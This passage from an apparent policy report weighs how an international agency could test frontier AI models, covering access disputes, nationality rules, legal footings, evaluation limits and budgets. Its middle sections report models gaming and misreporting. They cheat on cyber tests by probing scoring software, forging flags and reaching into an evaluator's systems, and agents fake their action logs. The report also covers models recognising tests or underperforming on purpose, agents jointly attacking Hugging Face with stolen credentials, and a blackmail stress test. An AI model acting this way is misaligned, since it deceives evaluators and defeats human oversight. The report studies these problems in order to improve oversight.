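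LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the White House request as the reason Anthropic withheld the model. This is likely but unconfirmed, and Mint says only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Anthropic said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, which is consistent with LBC's explanation. But OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. The request may have come later or not covered Astra, or OpenAI may not have followed it.

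The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). In a speech the next day, Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*).

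Narayan said the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Testing a Google model does not show that the White House withdrew its reported request, which concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the newest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

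An international agency would have even more trouble if a developer quietly withheld a model, because the agency would have to explain to dozens of member states why it had not tested it. It could at least publish which major models it had asked to test and which it had received. Developers and governments would then have to defend a refusal in public.

### When nationality decides who may test

The US government had already imposed a much wider restriction on Anthropic's models on 12 June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to cut off all foreigners, in the US or abroad, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The order followed concern about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards.

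Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. A member of the House of Lords said the company had received less than 90 minutes' notice.

An agency would know its employees' nationalities, so it could obey a similar order without shutting everyone out, but it might still be unable to finish its tests. If 15 of its 100 evaluators were American, the other 85 would have to stop work on the model, and the 15 might not include a virologist or anyone who could run the isolated network. Moving the evaluators to California would not help, because the order also applied to foreigners in the United States.

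The remaining team would also be less credible, because other governments would have reason to doubt a test of an American model if only Americans ran it. If China imposed the same rule on its developers, only Chinese evaluators could test Chinese models. The agency's tests would then be no more international than those of national institutes, even though member states were paying for an international agency.

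The timing of a suspension could do as much damage as the loss of staff. If the agency had 30 days to test a model before release, an 18-day suspension would leave 12 days, too few for a single attempt at some of the longest tasks, which can take 19 days. An access agreement should therefore extend the testing period by the length of any suspension.

The agency's founders could also ask governments to treat approved evaluators as international officials, regardless of nationality. Governments would probably want to vet each person in return, much as states can refuse individual IAEA inspectors. The agency could have evaluators of several nationalities vetted in advance for each specialism, so that one rejection would not stop a test. The United States seems very unlikely to give up every national security exception, but it might agree to give notice and a reason before using one.

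### Taking part and being in control

In the paper that described AEF-1, Adan and colleagues argue that helping with an evaluation is different from having the power to carry one out. They distinguish "design authority", which covers what to test and how to score it, from "infrastructure authority", which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access the test needs. They use the term "control gap" for cases where an institute can contribute a lot to the design but still can't run or repeat the test on its own terms.

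Their main example is Kenya's part in the 2025 joint exercise on AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but the exercise's leaders ran those tasks and scored them with their own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring system. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

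A shortage of money is only part of the explanation, because there is no record of Canada running models in any of the three joint exercises either. The published reports do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. By their standards, projects that African researchers designed but ran on infrastructure controlled by outsiders never achieved more than partial independence. The two projects in which Africans controlled both the design and the infrastructure achieved a high level of independence. One of these, a speech recognition study by the Ugandan group Sunbird AI, used about 20 hours of GPU time. That would cost $40 at $2 an hour, so control can be cheap when evaluators work with small models of their own. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence already includes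 the ability to run tests.

Britain has a control gap as well. Its institute designs excellent tests and has plenty of computing power, but it could not make Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1. Testing a model independently does not necessarily require holding its weights. Under the paper's definition, infrastructure counts as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls it for the length of the project and the provider cannot withdraw it at will. An agency could therefore gain much of the control it needs through a secure right to use a model on the developer's machines.

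### Four legal footings

An agency could base its right of access on a voluntary agreement, domestic law, licence conditions or a treaty. The table compares what would probably happen under each.

| Legal footing | If the developer refuses access | If its home government opposes access |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The agency can complain publicly | Access probably ends |
| Another country's law | The developer faces fines or loses that market | The developer must choose which government to obey |
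| Licence from the home government | The developer can lose its licence to train or sell models | The government can waive the condition |
| Treaty | The home government must make it comply | The government breaks the treaty, unless an exception applies |

Voluntary agreements are quick to make, and a cooperative developer may share more than a law would require. But Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thinks an institute that relies on voluntary agreements "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory.

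Developers say they would act on a warning. An Anthropic representative told British MPs that the company would withdraw a model if the institute or an intelligence agency gave it convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI's representative said his company could pause training or deployment, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Both said their companies do not always control models that other companies host. These promises are useful only if the institute can test the models.

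Domestic law can compel a developer to provide access, as Article 92 of the EU's AI Act does, but it may not cover a model that the developer keeps out of the country. The Act extends to AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* says it is unclear whether that would cover a model blocked in Europe that someone used to hack European systems.

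In the spring of 2026, the Commission would not say whether its AI Office had received access to Mythos. Germany's cybersecurity agency had held talks with Anthropic but could not test the model, while the UK institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain therefore got more access through voluntary cooperation than the EU is known to have got through its law. The Commission's powers only became enforceable in August, however, so this was not a fair test of the law.

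Licensing would give the agency more power over a reluctant developer. If a company needed a licence to train or sell a frontier model, its government could require it to give the agency access as a condition of the licence. The agency would not have to prove that a model was dangerous before testing it. But the agency would depend heavily on the government that issued the licence, which might not want foreign evaluators testing its most valuable technology.

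Biometric Update describes a lighter alternative proposed by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University. Developers would notify a regulator confidentially and take extra precautions only when a model had serious cyber capabilities and was likely to be used where it could do harm. This would spare smaller companies from broad testing requirements. But someone has to establish that the model has those capabilities, and without outside access, only people who work for the developer can do so.

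A treaty would be the best protection against a government that wanted its developers to withhold their models. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, citing the IAEA as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration calling for negotiations. States negotiating a treaty would have to decide whether to recognise one another's evaluations and whether an international body could enforce the rules itself.

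Treaties mainly bind governments, so each country would probably also need a law requiring its developers to admit the agency's evaluators. The treaty would have to guarantee a minimum testing period and specify the levels of access. Otherwise, a government could comply by giving evaluators two days of access through a chat interface. Above all, the United States and China would have to join. Without them, the agency would have a treaty right to test models only from countries that build few of the strongest ones, and would still need voluntary agreements or other countries' laws to test the rest.

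## Evaluating systems that match or exceed their evaluators

Even with full access to a model, the agency could reach the wrong verdict if the model was better than its staff at the work they were testing. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee. He compared six arrangements for governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. He suggests that making a company disclose more seems to work for a simple system, but much less well for one that can recognise a test and change its behaviour. He offers this only as a hypothesis, because he did all the ratings himself and the most capable systems in his sample may simply have been overseen by weaker institutions.

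The worry rests on three conditions for a sound verdict:

- The tests include tasks that the model fails. Otherwise evaluators learn only that its limit lies somewhere above their hardest test.
- The scorers can tell whether the model has done each task properly.
- The model behaves in tests as it would in use.

A very capable model may pass every test its evaluators have, give answers they cannot judge, and work out when they are testing it. Reassuring results would then be weak evidence that the model is safe, although evaluators could still trust many alarming ones.

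### When the model passes the hardest tests

METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on about 230 tasks. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the tasks were that long, according to The Decoder.

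If a model completed four of five tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Repeating the same five tasks would not help much, because models tend to succeed every time at some tasks and never at others. METR found that GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its limit. The choice of curve also affects the result. In March, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

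The UK institute has the same difficulty with hacking tests. Only six tasks in its main cyber suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a tight token limit. The institute keeps the limit so that it can compare models, because without it they succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon.

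The institute's two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps, still gave useful results in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. But both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so success does not show that it could break into a well-defended bank. The institute is building new ranges and adding active defences.

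METR has also made its tests harder by adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November it published new results under a title that describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The report put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

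At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach about 400 hours in a year. To measure how long people take on one task of that length, the agency might pay three experts for ten weeks each, which would cost $120,000 at $100 an hour. A set of 50 such tasks would cost $6 million, and models might pass most of them within months.

Harder tasks are also more likely to contain mistakes that nobody notices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the designers of ExploitGym, the test behind the attack on Hugging Face, estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. When a model fails a task that evaluators cannot solve themselves, they may not know whether the model or the task is at fault.

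### When the score is wrong

The UK institute checks its cyber tests for cheating, which it defines as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the task does not permit. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all the institute's cyber capability evaluations, and every model checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the target and probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage but could have worked against a less secure evaluator.

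When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute therefore uses another AI model to search the records for cheating, and its staff review the records by hand before it publishes results. As far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training affects cheating as well as ability, but they may still find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

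In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts, which made the result almost unusable.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
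| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. An agency in that position would be relying partly on the developer's own measurements.

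A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, but someone has to judge the quality of open-ended work. In METR's November tests, METR's staff did not consider any of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that experts can still recognise poor work by models in some difficult fields. If the models became better than the experts, a disagreement between them would no longer show that the model was wrong.

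Automatic scoring could also make an agency too worried. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with clear answers greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, which is much messier. He bases this on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. If he is right, an agency might restrict a model for an ability it has only in tidy, artificial tasks.

### When the model knows it is a test

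Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well during a test, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and then act differently in use. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on an isolated computer and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

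The Hugging Face attack provides recent figures on what agents do when they know they are being tested. The agents were working on ExploitGym tasks and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues examined the records of about 1,300 agents and found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Around 7% faked part of their record, for example by appearing to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which made their intentions easier to discover.

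A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness can weaken a good result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in use. The agency's tests catch 80% of models that would, and never fail a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it would misbehave falls to about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

Suppose an unsafe model recognises the tests nine times in ten and behaves well whenever it does. It would pass 92% of the time, so a pass would reduce the chance of misbehaviour only from 10% to about 9%.

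METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An agency could therefore read a clean record as evidence of either better training or better concealment. To tell which, it would need to see how the model behaved in ordinary use inside the company as well as in tests.

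Artificial tests can also make models look worse than they are. Researchers have argued over an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail after the experimenters closed off other options. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the study, said that such a stress test "doesn't represent normal usage", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often it would happen.

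### Judging work one could not do

Evaluators can partly overcome these problems because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors to check the answer. A security engineer who could not have devised an attack can still see whether it gives access to the target system.

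Checking helps only if the engineer checks the right thing. In ExploitGym, agents prove that an attack has worked by submitting a code called a flag. Within hours of starting to cooperate, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one without carrying out the attack. Checking also helps much less when evaluators want to show that a model *cannot* do something, because they would have to rule out every method it might use.

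Another reply is that inspectors do not need to be able to build what they inspect. Nobody can beat the best chess programs, but people can still rank them by making them play each other. An agency could have one model attack a network while another defended it, which would keep the test difficult as models improved. The result would show which model was stronger, but not how much harm either could do. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave differently when it is being inspected.

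AI tools can also help evaluators find what they would otherwise miss. The American centre, CAISI, says it has built one to search the records of its old tests for cheating. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). But the tool's strength matters. In experiments by METR (2026), one model secretly pursued a second task while another watched it, and detection depended on the two models' relative strength.

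### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much evaluators already depend on such tools. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 to find out what the agents had done, how they had cooperated and what reasoning they had written down. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

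Reading all the messages and files would have taken one person about 29 working weeks, at one minute each. The records of the agents' actions were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. If they averaged 3 million tokens, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to read them.

The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these copies often managed further copies. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits, and the copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then examined selected passages themselves. To see whether important records were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They estimated from this sample that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This kind of check is valuable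 because three people can do it without reading everything.

The AI analysis contained mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One copy of the AI left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The copies tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

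The investigators' findings on the main events seem fairly strong, because they could compare messages with the actions of the agents that sent and read them. Their descriptions of the agents' motives are less certain, since these depend more on which material GPT-5.6 Sol selected and how it summarised it. The investigators also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned changes would prevent it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

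### When the developer supplies the tools

OpenAI provided the model and the credits for free. Its security filters at first interfered with the analysis, so it gave the investigators a version without the filters. It also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators found OpenAI helpful, but a less cooperative company could have slowed them down without formally refusing anything.

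Another problem was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the investigators were using to analyse the misconduct. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had lied or misled them.

OpenAI also chose the period they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. Anthropic had similar control over a METR report in November, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the details would have helped others speed up.

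An agency could reduce its dependence by having a rival company's model do the same analysis. Suppose one model finds 60 suspicious records and another finds 50, with 40 appearing on both lists. If they make mistakes independently, the likely total is:

60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

The models found 70 different records between them, so they probably missed about five. They could have missed more, because models with similar training may overlook the same records. The agency should also hide some known examples among the records and count how many each model finds. Neither method would fully protect the agency if the models colluded, so staff would still need to read a random sample.

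### Does the agency need a frontier model of its own?

If the agency had its own frontier model, it could analyse other systems with a model that no developer could slow down, withdraw or monitor. It would also know how the model had been trained. Openly available models already provide some of this independence, but at hacking they are four to seven months behind the best closed models. If the same gap applied to software work, and the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best closed models could complete software tasks two to four times as long as the openly available ones could. The gap might be larger for models that developers had not yet released.

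Training its own model would be very expensive for the agency and would make it a competitor of the companies it judged. More importantly, owning the model would not guarantee that its answers were honest. Developers with far more staff have not managed to stop their models from cheating, so the agency would still have to check every important answer from its own model.

The agency would do better to start without a model of its own. It could run open models on its own machines for confidential work and use several developers' models for the hardest analysis, preferably under rules requiring developers to supply them on fixed terms. The table shows which verdicts the agency could still reach with this arrangement.

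| Verdict | Evidence needed | Possible without its own frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has this ability | A success that staff can repeat and check | Yes |
| This safeguard can fail | An attack that gets past it | Yes |
| The model is stronger than the last one | Results on the same secret tasks, some of which both models fail | Yes, until the tasks become too easy |
| The developer's evidence does not support its claim | The developer's records and a sample of repeated tests | Usually |
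| The model lacks this ability | Consistent failure in well-designed tests, even after extra training | Only for models well below the danger level |
| The model will behave safely in use | A reliable way to predict its behaviour outside tests | No, and owning a frontier model would not be enough |

The first four verdicts would be very useful to the agency if developers had to show that their models were safe enough to release, because it could then reject weak evidence without proving that a model was dangerous. But if the rules demanded proof that a model lacked a dangerous ability, even a careful developer might eventually be unable to provide it. Governments would need to decide whether to block such a model or accept other evidence, such as proof that the developer could limit who used it, detect misuse and shut it down quickly.

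## What the bodies have in common, and what an agency would cost

The seven bodies described so far range from a testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year to a laboratory with about $1.8 billion. The IAEA row in the table covers only the Department of Safeguards, and its budget is the 2026 allocation for nuclear verification in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The figures for EMBL's staff and budget are rough. Dollar amounts assume $1.33 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro and $1.25 to the Swiss franc.

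| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Pay basis | Tenure rule | Source of compute | Source of access to what it studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 848 | €171 million ($197 million) | UN common system | Normally seven years | Its own, for analysis | Agreements with states |
| CERN | 2,575 | CHF 1.44 billion ($1.8 billion) | Own scale, compared with high-tech companies | Five to eight years, then a competition to stay | Its own, plus about 170 national centres | Owns the collider |
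| ECMWF | 578 | £189 million ($252 million) | Scale of the Co-ordinated Organisations | Renewable fixed-term contracts | Its own supercomputer | Shared observations and its own archive |
| EMBL | About 1,900 | About €300 million ($345 million) | Own scale | Nine years for most staff | Mostly its own | Its own instruments and public databases |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical | £66 million ($88 million) | Civil service pay plus an allowance | None published | National supercomputers and developers' machines | Developers' consent |
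| US centre | A few dozen | $10 million | Federal pay bands | None published | Mostly developers' machines | Developers' consent; open weights |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, many not technical | Part of the Commission's | EU staff scales | Six years for contract agents | Possibly European supercomputers | A legal right |

All seven bodies borrow expertise, but on very different terms. CERN's visitors come with their salaries already paid because they want its data. The IAEA's donors want safeguards to work, and they choose what to give. The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but new methods and tools depend heavily on donations, according to *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The report lists 17 capabilities for which the IAEA's safeguards department most needs outside help, including AI tools for analysis. When the IAEA published its agency-wide plans for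 2026, €188 million of the €759 million total had no funding. An AI agency would need new tests for each generation of models, so it could not safely rely on donors for them.

CERN, ECMWF and EMBL each control something scarce that outsiders want to use. The three AI bodies own nothing comparable and mostly study systems that belong to others. Britain's body has the most testers but needs developers' permission to test. The EU AI Office has a legal right to test but far fewer people to do it. Only the IAEA has both a legal right to inspect and a large trained staff.

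### Three designs

States could give the agency its own laboratory. They could instead set up a small secretariat that assigned tests to national institutes, much as the IAEA sends samples to a network of laboratories. Or the agency could hire private evaluators.

A central laboratory would be the slowest to start, because it would have to train its staff and find secure premises. A secretariat could commission its first test within months because the institutes already have staff, though they would put their own governments' work first. Private evaluators could also start quickly, but they are few and already in demand.

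The central laboratory would be the most independent from developers, and no single government would employ its staff. The secretariat could limit national bias by sending every model to two institutes outside the developer's home country. That would be hard to arrange for American models if the US government again restricted foreign testing. Private evaluators would be more independent from governments but the least independent from developers.

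A central laboratory could also recruit from the most countries, unless its members insisted on vetting rules that excluded most applicants. The secretariat could draw only on countries that already had a capable institute. Private contracting would probably produce the narrowest range of nationalities, since the best-known evaluators are American or British.

Knowledge would be safest in a central laboratory that let its technical staff stay. National institutes would spread the knowledge across several countries, so one government's reorganisation would not destroy all of it. The agency could require private evaluators to hand over copies of every test, log and failed attempt, but the people who understood them would leave when the contract ended.

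The IAEA only partly fits the secretariat design, because it has two laboratories of its own and checks the work of the others. Even so, its priorities include better quality control across the network and timely replacement of ageing instruments. A secretariat for AI would need enough engineers to repeat some of the institutes' tests and would have to help weaker institutes keep up. The best starting point is probably a secretariat with a small laboratory, which could take on more of the testing as it grew. Private evaluators could fill gaps in specialist areas.

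### Belfield's route to an agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks an agency could grow out of the national institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) divides the process into five phases.

| Phase | Belfield's plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes test the GPT-5 generation of models | Britain and the US test many models before release |
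| 2 | The institutes share data, test together and specialise | Three published joint tests and a guide to good practice |
| 3 | Governments agree risk thresholds and safeguards at AI summits, perhaps with a permanent secretariat | Joint declarations, but no binding thresholds |
| 4 | Monitors compare companies' conduct with their promises and the rules, and try out remote checks on chips | Some national and state laws, but no international monitoring |
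| 5 | Inspectors visit the largest data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the chips' monitoring features | No international inspections |

Belfield's agency would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries benefit from AI. He notes that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that it had no model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding. States would have a strong incentive to join, because members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. He expects the United States and its allies to found the agency without China.

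The plan depends on developers continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that. He also expected a new generation of models only every one to two years, which would keep monitoring cheap. But in 2026 Anthropic produced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about six months. An agency that planned for one big test a year would have missed most of them. The five phases also lack a staffing plan, although monitoring and inspections need far more people than a summit.

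### What the network has done so far

The institutes in Belfield's second phase already have an international network. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which chaired it first. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced that Britain had become its coordinator.

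For the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts ran Meta's Llama 3.1 on three public benchmarks, meeting weekly to compare their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that they used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results. Britain, Singapore and Japan led a test of safety in different languages, published in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries also led the exercise on AI agents that July.

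Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after that one. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the last one. A secretariat could therefore share work among more institutes than the two or three leading ones. But these exercises were meant to improve methods, and they do not show that the institutes could finish an urgent test of an unreleased model in time.

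In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping logs. France's institute separately advised evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and ask what decision the result might change. The network plans more guidance, particularly on agents.

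None of the network's main announcements mentions a budget or staff of its own. At its launch, governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. None of this money was for running joint tests. The largest pledges were $7.2 million from South Korea over four years, $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID and $3 million from the Knight Foundation. The total is about $11 million only if it counts just the first year of South Korea's money. The United States closed USAID in 2025, so its pledge may never have reached researchers.

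In Paris on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies recognised the network's role in making evaluations comparable and available in more regions, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public store of tests and results. But developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which gives the institutes no new right of access. The United States did not sign, and the declaration includes no money for the network.

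### Two budgets

The small version below is a secretariat with a modest laboratory. It has 60 staff and arranges tests of 10 models a year. The large version has 400 staff and tests 30 models, mostly in its own laboratory. The yearly cost of either is:

staff × cost per head + models × (tokens + outside evaluators) + cost of chips

A technical post costs $350,000 a year. This is made up of about $234,000 for a new P-5's net pay and pension in Geneva, an $80,000 technical allowance, and $36,000 for benefits such as health insurance and school fees. Other posts cost $220,000 a year. Premises, security and travel add $60,000 to the cost of every post.

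Each model goes through three sets of week-long tasks. The tokens cost roughly $700,000 a set with discounts for stored input, or about $2 million per model. Ten outside evaluators working for two months cost about $600,000. In the small version, two institutes split the tests on each model, and each supplies ten evaluators. In the large version, one institute repeats part of the agency's work. Both versions rent chips all year at $2 an hour.

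| Yearly cost, $ million | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff (40 or 250) | 14.0 | 87.5 |
| Other staff (20 or 150) | 4.4 | 33.0 |
| Premises, security and travel | 3.6 | 24.0 |
| Tokens (10 or 30 models) | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Outside evaluators | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| The agency's own chips (64 or 1,000) | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| Total | 55.1 | 240.0 |

These totals exclude the cost of fitting out a secure building and any inspections of data centres.

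The small version would cost five and a half times as much as the American centre but less than two-thirds as much as the British institute. The large version would cost about a fifth more than the IAEA's nuclear verification work and slightly less than ECMWF. If thirty states shared its cost equally, each would pay $8 million a year. It would spend $600,000 per member of staff, between ECMWF's $435,000 and CERN's $700,000, which seems plausible for a body that needs a lot of computing.

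Developers spend far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, before its most expensive recent models. At that rate, the large agency's yearly budget would have covered less than two weeks of OpenAI's computing.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The low token cost is for the cheapest model priced earlier, with discounts and a third fewer attempts. The high token cost is for GPT-6 Astra without discounts. The low staff cost leaves out the technical allowance, and the high staff cost raises take-home pay enough to match a developer's $600,000 offer.

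| Assumption | Range | Small total, $ million | Large total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per model | $750,000 to $16 million | 43 to 195 | 203 to 660 |
| Number of technical staff | Half to double | 47 to 72 | 189 to 343 |
| Models tested | Half to double | 39 to 87 | 201 to 318 |
| The agency's own chips | One-fifth to five times as many | 54 to 60 | 226 to 310 |
| Cost of a technical post | $270,000 to $450,000 | 52 to 59 | 220 to 265 |

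Token costs make by far the largest difference to the budget. Matching a $600,000 offer for all 250 technical staff would add only $25 million to the large budget, or about 10%. Governments would save more by making developers supply the tokens for compulsory tests than by holding down salaries. This would reduce the large total to $180 million and the small one to $35 million.

The token bill could also rise quickly. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, and each doubling required 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, tests at the limit of a model's ability would need five to ten times as many tokens after a year. At unchanged prices, the large agency's token bill would grow from $60 million to $300–600 million. Cheaper tokens might offset some of that increase, but a fixed budget would be risky. The IAEA's member states rejected a 3.8% increase to cover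 rising prices and kept its 2026 regular budget at the 2025 level. An AI agency with a frozen budget might have to test fewer models or give them shorter tasks just as they became more capable.
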